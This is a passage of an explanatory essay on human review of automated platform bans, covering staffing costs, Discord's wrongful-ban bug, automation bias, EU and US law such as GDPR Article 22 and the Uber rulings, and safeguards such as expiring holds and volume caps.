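Suppose a service produces 100,000 flags a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. Reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. If only proposed bans need approval, and they make up 2% of flags, reviewing those 2,000 cases takes 100 hours, or 13 people. The daily wage bill falls from $100,000 to about $2,000 at $20 an hour, the rate Tonneau and colleagues assumed for moderators in their study of hateful tweets.

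Thirteen people is a minimum. Covering seven days a week with people who work five raises the number to 18. Three minutes is also very little time to decide whether to close an account that someone has used for 15 years. If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every proposal, the service needs 125 people a day, which is still a fifth of the original 625.

A service that handles ban proposals in many languages needs more reviewers. If it has proposals in 30 languages, it needs qualified people for all of them, even those with few cases. The 2% also has to include every action that amounts to a ban, such as an indefinite suspension, because otherwise an operator can employ fewer reviewers by renaming the penalty.

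Human review of ordinary removals costs far more, but ranking posts reduces the cost. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and people reviewed the highest-ranked first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the system prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The estimate relies on reviewers judging hate speech well, but the study's annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as hateful.

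### Discord's bans from May to July 2026

Discord already had human review when it wrongly banned thousands of users. When its image matching flags an upload, the software is supposed to pause the user's uploads until someone on the Trust & Safety team reviews the flag. From May 2026, a bug made the software ban the account instead. Staff reviewed the flags and cleared the users, but the same bug kept the software from lifting the bans.

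Reports differ on how many accounts Discord mistakenly banned. Discord's support team explained the bans in a thread on X, which a forum user, donn, copied into *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. The thread gives around 8,200 accounts "from May 2026 through last week, plus the 200 more this past weekend", or about 8,400 in total. *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, from GMX, quotes Stanislav Vishnevskiy, the company's chief technology officer, who wrote of about 200 users that weekend and about 8,000 more since May. PetaPixel gives 8,200 for the whole period.

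The most likely total is 8,400. Vishnevskiy may have rounded 8,200 down to 8,000. A total of 8,200 would mean that Discord had counted the last 200 twice in its more detailed statement. Vishnevskiy also said that only those 200 had posted grid-like pictures, such as chessboards or Minecraft inventories. The other users had posted other harmless images, so grids explain only a small part of the failure.

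Discord said in its thread that an employee always reviews flagged content "before any action is taken". That was untrue for these users, who were banned before the review. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* said it was hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. By Discord's account, the reviewers cleared the accounts, but the software did not apply their decisions.

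Fail-safe defaults could have prevented nearly all of the harm. No reviewer had approved a ban, so an action service that required a recorded approval would have returned an error and left the accounts open. The check has to come immediately before the change to the account, because a check on incoming requests would have missed the bug if the action service itself turned a valid pause request into a ban. The pause could also have been set to expire unless someone renewed it.

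A nightly check for accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned would have been an easy second safeguard, since every match had to be an error. If the bans were spread evenly from the start of May, the check would have found about 130 new ones each day. Instead, Discord publicly acknowledged the problem after a week of complaints from users. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates the acknowledgement to 7 July. Discord says it has reinstated everyone, but Windows Central reports that a note added by users of X disputes this.

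### Reports to the police

The forum user donn raised the Discord case because of Chat Control, the nickname for proposed European Union rules on scanning private messages. Under such rules, donn argued, the same mistake would also have led to police reports. No company can undo a police search the way Discord could reopen its users' accounts.

United States law does not require companies to look for child sexual abuse material, but when they learn of any, they must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to find out where the suspect lives and chooses which police force to inform, often a regional task force on internet crimes against children. Investigators can then ask a judge for warrants to search the person's accounts, home and devices. Companies that knowingly fail to report face fines,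 while the law largely protects companies that mistakenly report material in good faith. Companies therefore have good reason to report doubtful cases.

#### *United States v. Wilson*

In June 2015, Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails matched images that Google employees had earlier classified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported him automatically, without anyone opening his files. An investigator in San Diego looked at the images without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

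In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, held that the investigator's viewing of the files violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they may not go further without a warrant. The investigator went further by seeing what the pictures showed, since Google had learned only that the files matched. The government argued that the matching was reliable, and the court replied that reliability could help police get a warrant but did not remove the need for one. The court vacated Wilson's federal conviction.

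Other courts are divided. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had allowed police to open files after a match. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit sided with the *Wilson* court but let the evidence stand because the police had acted in good faith.

*Wilson* restricts the police and does not require companies to review files, but it gives them a practical reason to do so. Police in those states need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed, and a child in danger may have to wait while they get one. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that platforms often failed to state in their reports whether an employee had viewed the file. When a report omits this, the police may lose time even if an employee did view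 it.

#### A father's photographs for the doctor

A human reviewer can look at a file and still be wrong. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Kashmir Hill, New York Times, 2022) describes such a case. In February 2021, a nurse asked a San Francisco couple for pictures of their son's swollen genitals before a video consultation. The father took them on his phone, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. The phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. After a human review, Google closed the father's account and reported him.

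Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. So they were looking for a medical explanation, but the best evidence for one was in the family's messages to the clinic. The reviewers saw only the file, which gave them little more information than the classifier had, so their agreement with the classifier was weak evidence that it was right.

The police obtained warrants for Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history and messages, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him because his email address and phone number were both with Google and had stopped working. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

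Asking Mark for an explanation before reporting him might have resolved the matter, but the same question would warn an actual abuser, who could then destroy evidence or threaten the child. Google could more easily have avoided closing his account, because the reporting duty did not require it. It could have removed the pictures, preserved a copy for the police and left his phone number working until they finished investigating.

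Meta seems to have made a similar mistake with Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand. She told FutureFive that after nine months without her accounts, she learned the cause was footage of her toddler running around at the beach. It is not known whether a person approved that decision.

#### The quality of the reports

Germany's federal police, the BKA, said in 2025 that it had received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and that about 48% concerned nothing criminal under German law. Some of these may describe material that is illegal in the United States, so 48% is not a false positive rate. Dismissing them at 15 minutes each would still occupy about 15 full-time officers for a year.

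Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it collected for training models. Amazon did not tell NCMEC where the material came from, so police could do almost nothing with the reports. The Guardian reported the following month that investigators had described many of Meta's tips as "junk", including in testimony in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company.

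The German and American evidence shows that many reports are useless to police, but it does not separate automated reports from those a person had checked, so it cannot show how much human approval improves them. The Amazon case suggests that approval would not always help, since a reviewer could have confirmed every image without adding the missing information about where the images came from.

### Automation bias

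Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence available to them contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans while being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

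Errors on that scale would defeat much of the purpose of having people approve bans. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily proposals in the staffing example are wrong. If reviewers approve all the correct ones and reject 90 of the wrong ones, 99.5% of the resulting bans are correct. If they reject only 20 of the wrong ones, 96% are correct, compared with 95% for the software alone. That is below the roughly 97% needed, under the earlier illustrative values, for a ban to do more good than removing the post.

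Moderators may be less suggestible than radiologists. Most experiments on the problem use other professions or members of the public. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied professional moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, but they measured speed. Explanations that pointed to the relevant parts of a post and the policy made moderators 7.4% faster, while generic explanations made no difference and were often ignored. Faster decisions lower staffing costs, but they don't show that moderators catch more of the software's mistakes.

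The design of the task also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with machine suggestions. When participants had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. A review tool that lets moderators approve a ban with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would probably cause the same problem. An operator could require a reason for both decisions, or only for approving the ban.

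Researchers have tested several ways to make people think for themselves:

- **Deciding first.** In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that interrupted quick agreement, for example by asking people to decide before they saw the machine's suggestion. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best.
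- **Showing evidence without a verdict.** In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave fact-checkers different kinds of AI assistance. Showing the model's label, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance. Search results and evidence alone led people to trust it more appropriately.

A moderation tool could combine the two by hiding the proposed ban until the reviewer has judged the post. Reviewers in a queue of suspected child abuse would still know what the software suspects. Mixing in posts that no detector has flagged would make the queue less suggestive, but it would add work.

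A more accurate detector can make its reviewers less attentive. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A moderator who sees one wrong proposal in 100 is in much the same position. Operators can test for this by adding cases they know to be innocent. If a reviewer who handles 160 cases a day gets eight such tests a day, the operator will have 160 results after 20 working days, enough to tell whether that reviewer is approving nearly everything. The action service must block any ban approved in a test.

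### What Meta said would stay with people

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said that people would still play "a key role" in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta makes a stronger commitment on a separate page, updated on 19 March, where it says that expert teams make the final decision on those appeals and inform law enforcement when the law requires it.

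Neither document guarantees that a person will approve an account closure. Under Meta's wording, software could close an account and reject the first appeal, and a person might see the case only if it reached a final appeal. The written protection for police reports is firmer, but it does not specify whether an employee must view the file or only oversee the process.

Later reports raise doubts about the commitment on appeals. Constantin describes the rejection of Camille Hanson's appeal as automated, and reports that Meta laid off thousands of staff in the following months, including people who had reviewed accounts and appeals. Another user, Jasmine Ault, said that Meta closed her case within minutes and allowed no further appeal, according to TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me*. She paid for faster support and still reached only a chatbot. A human reviewer with three minutes per case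 could also answer that quickly, but would hardly be exercising the careful expert judgement that Meta's page implies.

The move away from human review began before the announcement. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human moderation in 2025, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. These figures cover moderation generally, so they do not show that Meta broke its promise about appeals. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so cutting reviewers leaves fewer new decisions for training and checking them.

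Meta said it would move to AI-first enforcement only where the technology consistently outperformed its existing systems in all its tests. The average of 13% fewer mistakes does not show whether every category and language met that condition. Employees told the Guardian in November that the systems often misread context, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff describe "skeleton teams", some half their former size, and that one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that Meta had disbanded them. Meta replied that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

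Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) adds figures from Repro Uncensored. The group recorded 657 incidents across all platforms in the first half of 2026. Of these, 514 concerned Meta, so the rise from 210 in 2025 is smaller than other coverage suggested. Appeals were reported in 296 cases, but only 98 of those had a documented response, and it is unclear how many of the responses came from a person.

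## Laws that reserve some decisions for people

Meta and Discord chose where to use human reviewers, and either company can change that choice. In the European Union, the law limits which decisions a company may leave to software. The broadest limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Permanently closing an account that someone earns a living from clearly affects them this seriously, but putting a warning label on one photograph almost certainly does not.

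In less clear cases, whether the effect of a decision is significant can depend on how the person uses the account. In July 2024 the Amsterdam district court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the social network X, which had automatically reduced the visibility of Danny Mekić's account. His professional use of the account helped to make the effect significant, so someone who only posted holiday pictures might well have lost.

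Software may still decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

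The contract exception matters most to platforms, because every user has accepted terms of service. European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a company cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work. A platform can plausibly argue that only software can stop thousands of spam registrations an hour, but the same argument would be harder to make for the 2,000 daily ban proposals in the earlier staffing example, which 13 people could review. Even where the exception applies, Article 22 guarantees the user a review by a person, though this may happen only after the ban.

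### When a score counts as the decision

Many companies buy scores from a supplier and take the final step themselves. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this arrangement. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

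The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and the bank did not know how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

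The ruling could affect companies that sell scores to platforms. If a marketplace closes nearly every account that a supplier gives a high fraud score, the supplier may count as making the decision. A classifier such as Hive's, which Bluesky uses, is less like the SCHUFA case because it scores pictures rather than predicting a person's behaviour. The judgment does not settle whether that difference matters, or how often a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

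### What courts accept as human involvement

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a driver lost their account only after two employees on the company's risk team agreed. Four drivers sued, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted the employees' decision as human intervention.

A month later the same court annulled Uber's automated dismissals of other drivers and ordered the company to reinstate them. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that Uber did not take part in the case and the court ruled by default, so the judgment is weak authority on human review.

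On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber's internal rules required its employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced these three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a blocked driver before a final decision. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

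The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. Uber followed the same general procedure for all four drivers, so each result depended on what it could show its staff had done in that case. Having a second reviewer did not help Uber when it could not show that either reviewer had examined anything. The ruling does not require an interview before every ban, but a platform that has not questioned the user will need other evidence that its reviewers considered the case.

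#### The right to an explanation

In two linked cases, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola asked how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their probability of fraud. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, that the court largely granted these requests and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. However, the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision but relies mostly on an algorithm.

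Under this limit, a driver has a right to know how Uber reached a decision only if software made it, but may need that information to show that software made it. The court reduced this problem by expecting Uber to explain what its employees had done.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied with the April ruling to provide the information and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

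#### The €825 million fine

Regulators can also enforce Article 22. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the second-largest GDPR fine so far (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

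The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and permanently deactivated drivers with persistently low ratings, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026), *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*. Uber denies automating the permanent deactivations. It says the suspensions were usually brief and that people reviewed any permanent closure for fraud, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Uber plans to appeal. If the decision stands, platforms cannot assume that a suspension falls outside Article 22 just because it is temporary, at least when it stops someone earning. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for the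 regulator's finding.

A Dutch collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, tests whether Article 22 also covers Uber's automated pay and ride allocation. Although one missed ride does little harm, thousands of these decisions together determine a driver's income.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a person who finds work through an app to be "taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees, and it covers decisions of "equivalent detriment", so a platform cannot avoid it by calling a suspension something else.

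The platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to override the systems and are protected from dismissal for doing so. These requirements apply to people who oversee and evaluate the systems, but the text does not expressly extend them to whoever approves a suspension. A platform could therefore argue that one click by an untrained employee is enough to approve one. A court would probably read the provisions together, since otherwise the rule would achieve very little.

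Under this rule, software cannot suspend a driver by itself even if a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m., so a person has to be available to do it. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, which is trivial for Uber but not for a small delivery app.

#### Which states have acted

EU member states had to pass national laws implementing the directive by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), citing EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had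 laws giving platform workers employee status, but those laws are separate from the rule on human decisions.

In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late states to court. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a separate directive on whistleblowers.

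The delay affects workers directly, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A driver in Berlin cannot rely directly on the new rule in a lawsuit against Uber, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. The driver can use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies without national legislation, but its exceptions may apply.

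### Proportionate bans under the Digital Services Act

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their content rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and to take users' fundamental rights into account. It limits the penalty but does not require a person to make the decision. If removing a post would solve the problem, a platform will find it hard to justify closing the account. The Oversight Board found that Instagram had no general suspension between a warning and a ban, so Instagram would have to explain why no intermediate penalty was workable.

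Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see that it is illegal without any real analysis. The platform must assess each case individually and consider at least how many illegal items the user posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where it can tell, what the user intended.

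Considering what share of a user's items are illegal protects people who post a lot. Five illegal items are half the posts of someone who has posted ten times, but only 0.05% of the listings of a shop with 10,000. Facebook's published penalty scale depends only on the number of strikes, so under that scale alone both would get the same penalty.

Most of the bans described so far would fall outside Article 23, which does not cover:

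- **Lawful content that breaks a platform's own rules.** Spam and nudity are common examples.
- **Content whose illegality is not obvious.** A defamation claim may depend on facts that the platform cannot check.
- **A single violation.** The preamble lets platforms take stricter measures over serious crimes such as child sexual abuse material, so Article 23 does not prevent an immediate permanent ban.
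- **Account-level reasons**, such as a false identity or evasion of an earlier ban.
- **Bans by small companies.** Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt.

In these cases, users have to rely on the general duty of proportionality and on the Act's rules about reasons and complaints. Small companies are exempt from Article 23 but not from Article 14(4).

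### Looser rules in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change, and it makes most automated decisions lawful if the company provides safeguards. The company must tell people about a significant decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

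Under British law, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The test for whether a reviewer is only nominal is therefore close to the Amsterdam court's, but failing it has a milder consequence. The company must provide the safeguards but does not need one of the EU's three exceptions.

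The Act creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including crime prevention, for which a company can use personal data without weighing its interests against the person's. But a company cannot rely on this list to take a significant decision by software alone. A platform that automatically bans suspected fraudsters must therefore use another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires that weighing.

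The EU may loosen its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the same decision, which would defeat the argument that 13 reviewers could handle the bans. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the proposal becomes law. Eduverse lists the original Article 22 as still in force.

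No general federal law in the United States requires a person to make the decision to ban a user. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over removing content or closing accounts, and their terms of service usually give them wide discretion. Narrower laws cover particular services, such as the law in the Bank of America case that requires reported thefts to be investigated. Seattle gives workers on delivery and other gig apps a right to human review of deactivations.

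From January 2027, California's privacy regulations impose duties on businesses that let software replace human judgement in significant decisions. These are decisions about lending and payment services, housing, education, work and health care, so the regulations may apply to closing a payment account but probably not to an ordinary social media ban.

### A seller banned by a classifier

Suppose a sole trader in Belgium sells second-hand watches on a large online marketplace. A classifier gives her account a score of 0.97 for selling counterfeits. A reviewer sees the score and an approval button, and approves the ban. He approves 1,600 bans in an eight-hour shift, or one every 18 seconds.

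Article 22 of the GDPR is her best argument. Losing the account ends a contract and cuts off her income, so the effect is significant. She would have to dispute that the reviewer really took part. The marketplace would then have to explain what he did, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance. If she had traded through a company, the company could not have used Article 22, which protects only individuals.

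The 18 seconds, the missing photographs of the watches, and the reviewer's results on test cases known to be innocent would be better evidence than his approval rate. A high approval rate would not settle whether his involvement was nominal, because if 99% of proposed bans are correct, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. If he approved bans in 97 of 100 innocent test cases, however, his involvement was nominal.

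The marketplace might then claim that automated bans are necessary for its contract with her. It would have to explain why it could not give reviewers more time. Even if the claim succeeded, it would still have to give her access to a person who could reverse the decision.

If the seller wins, a court may annul the ban, as the Amsterdam court did in its default judgment. The marketplace could ban her again after a proper review. She can also claim compensation, but only for losses that the breach caused. If her watches were genuine and she lost €3,000 of profit a month for eight months, she could claim €24,000. If they were fake, a proper review would have led to the same ban, and she would probably get little or nothing. She can complain to the data protection authority without paying for a lawsuit, but any fine goes to the state.

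The other laws would treat her case differently.

| Law | Does it apply to her ban? | What the outcome depends on | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14(4) | Yes | Whether a milder step, such as removing the listings, would have been enough | A lighter penalty or compensation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Only if she frequently listed obvious fakes | Whether she had a warning, and the number and share of illegal listings | A timed suspension after a warning |
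| Platform Work Directive | Almost certainly not, because the marketplace sells her goods and does not organise her work | Not applicable | None |
| UK rules, if she and the marketplace were British | Yes | Whether the marketplace informed her and offered a real human review | A review, and compensation for any loss the breach caused |
| US law, if both were American | No general rule applies | The marketplace's terms of service | Usually none |

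The marketplace could have avoided most of this dispute by asking her for purchase invoices and giving the reviewer time to read them. The invoices might also have shown that her watches were genuine.

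## Temporary holds, volume caps and automatic stops

The Belgian seller could claim compensation only after she had lost months of income. An operator that fails to prevent a mistake can still keep the harm from growing that large. It can make the system's first action a hold that expires automatically, cap the number of accounts the system acts against, and set an automatic stop that suspends the system's power to act when it behaves abnormally.

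### When a hold costs less than a ban

A hold restricts an account until someone has reviewed the case or a time limit runs out. With p as the probability of a violation and C as the harm of banning an innocent user, as before, an immediate ban does an average of (1 − p)C of harm to innocent people. A hold followed by a review costs:

(1 − p)h + k + pL

Here h is the harm the short restriction does to an innocent user, k is the cost of the review, and L is the harm a real violator can still do before the review ends.

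Suppose a hold stops the user from uploading anything for a day, with h = 2, k = 0.5 and L = 1. C is 190, as in the earlier example of a permanent ban. All these values are illustrative.

| Probability of a violation | Cost of an immediate ban | Cost of a one-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 38 | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 1.9 | 1.51 |
| 0.999 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

The immediate ban is better than the hold only when p is above about 0.992. If banning a real violator prevents 10 units of harm, the hold is better than doing nothing when p is above about 0.23. Most flags that worry an operator probably have a p between these two figures.

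The formula assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. At p = 0.95, if reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of innocent cases, the expected loss from the hold rises from 1.55 to 2.5. If they confirm 80%, the rate at which inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, it rises to 9.15, which is hardly better than banning everyone immediately.

The harm done during a temporary hold depends on what the hold blocks. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), a paper on the order in which moderators should review posts, treats the harm from a post as proportional to the views it collects while it waits for review. Hiding a harmful picture prevents most of that harm. Threats in private messages do harm even when only the recipient sees them, and a pause on uploads does not stop them.

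A read-only hold would stop both, but it restricts an innocent user more. If it doubles h to 4 and cuts L to 0.1, it does less expected harm than the upload pause when p is above about 0.69, and more when p is below that.

Bluesky used an even milder restriction, putting replies that its software flagged as toxic behind an extra click. Bluesky explained in its 2025 transparency report that this kept the replies readable "in case we get it wrong". Daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79%. Some of that fall is because people don't report replies they never open, but the change was meant to spare people those replies.

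### Late reviews and end dates

If h and L both grow by the same amount each day, the upload pause in the example is better than an immediate ban at p = 0.95 for only about eight and a half days. The read-only hold stays better for about 30 days. An operator that expects slow reviews therefore needs a hold that blocks more of what a violator could do.

Reviews can slow down suddenly. According to Bluesky's moderation report for 2024, its moderators handled most reports within 40 minutes until late August, when a wave of new users from Brazil pushed reports to as many as 50,000 a day and created the year's first backlog.

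A backlog also lasts longer than the problem that caused it. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 holds a day and normally receive 800, and a bug adds 5,000 in one afternoon. The next person put on hold waits about five days. The queue takes 25 days to clear, because the reviewers have time for only 200 extra cases a day.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, build this effect into a model of human review. They note that platforms usually send a post to a reviewer if its score falls between two fixed thresholds, even when the queue is already full. Their algorithm adds a post only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software exceeds the delay it would cause for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

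The paper measures how far each method falls short of the best result the available reviewers could achieve. If software alone or people alone make every decision, the average shortfall can grow in proportion to how long posts attract views. With the paper's algorithm, it grows only with the square root of that time. The model assumes reviewers make no mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. An operator can apply the same idea to holds by requiring a higher score for a new hold when the queue is long.

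Every hold should have an end date from the start, and the servers should check that date whenever the user tries to do something, so that no other program has to lift the hold. If every restriction that no person had approved had had an end date, the accounts that Discord's reviewers had cleared would have reopened despite the bug.

With a limit of three days, about 2,000 of the 5,000 extra holds in the example would lapse without a review. That is the right result for users held because of a bug, but it also releases any real violators in the group. The operator can keep the flagged posts hidden after an account reopens, and a senior reviewer can extend a hold once if the account looks dangerous. Users also need to know when a hold will end. Bluesky promised to state the length and end date of any suspension in its notices, and to end a suspension immediately when an appeal succeeds.

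### Files and messages during a lockout

Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board about their closed Meta accounts said they could not download their own content. The Board's principles ask platforms to let users download their record of violations, penalties and appeals. A platform could also let them download their photographs, contacts and messages. In the earlier example, the harm of a mistaken ban rose from 190 units to 990 when the platform also locked the user's money and files. Letting the user export the files removes their share of that increase.

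In the European Union, Article 15 of the GDPR already gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, even after a company has closed their account. But the company generally has a month to respond, which is too long for someone who needs tomorrow's client list.

An export needs some limits:

- The platform should leave out the flagged files until a person has reviewed them, since it may not hand illegal material back.
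- If someone may have hijacked the account, the platform should check the user's identity first. It should also warn the owner at the address it had on file before the suspected hijacking, and wait a day or two before releasing anything.

Deleting a user's data is a separate power from closing the account, and a company cannot undo the deletion. If a platform deletes everything 30 days after a ban and an appeal takes 40 days, a user who wins the appeal gets back an empty account. The countdown to deletion should therefore start only when the last appeal has ended. Keeping data longer is a privacy risk because a later breach could expose it, so users should be able to ask for earlier deletion unless the police need the data as evidence.

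### Volume caps

A volume cap is a fixed maximum number of actions that a system may take in a given period. It limits the number of wrong actions a fault can cause to the cap multiplied by the time until someone notices. If a program may ban 200 accounts an hour and staff discover a fault after six hours, the program has made at most 1,200 wrong bans.

Bluesky's rule engine caps the number of takedowns and reports it can make each day. A copy of its code on Tangled, a site where programmers share code, includes a test with a deliberately broken rule that takes down every post. The test feeds the rule twice as many posts as the daily quota allows, each from a different account, and checks that takedowns stop exactly at the quota. A second test does the same for a rule that reports every post. The quotas are in a separate configuration, so the tests don't show how many wrong takedowns the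 caps would allow.

If a daily cap resets at midnight, a fault that begins at 11:50 p.m. can use up two days' quota in 20 minutes. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this.

Caps do little against slow failures. Discord's bug caused only about 130 to 230 wrongful bans a day, depending on when in May it began. That is fewer than ten an hour, so a cap of 200 an hour would never have stopped the bans. If the bug lasted nine weeks, such a cap would have allowed more than 300,000 wrongful bans.

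The overall cap can rarely be set low enough to catch this, because it has to leave room for correct bans. Bluesky applied about 5,500 takedown labels to accounts on an average day in 2025, and a cap below that would have blocked ordinary enforcement. Separate caps for each detector and each kind of action can be much tighter. Discord's process did not allow bans for unreviewed image matches, so the right cap for those bans was zero.

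When a program reaches its cap, any further cases should go into a queue for people to review, with temporary holds in the most urgent ones. If the program discarded the extra cases, real violators would escape just because the software found them after the cap was reached.

### Automatic stops

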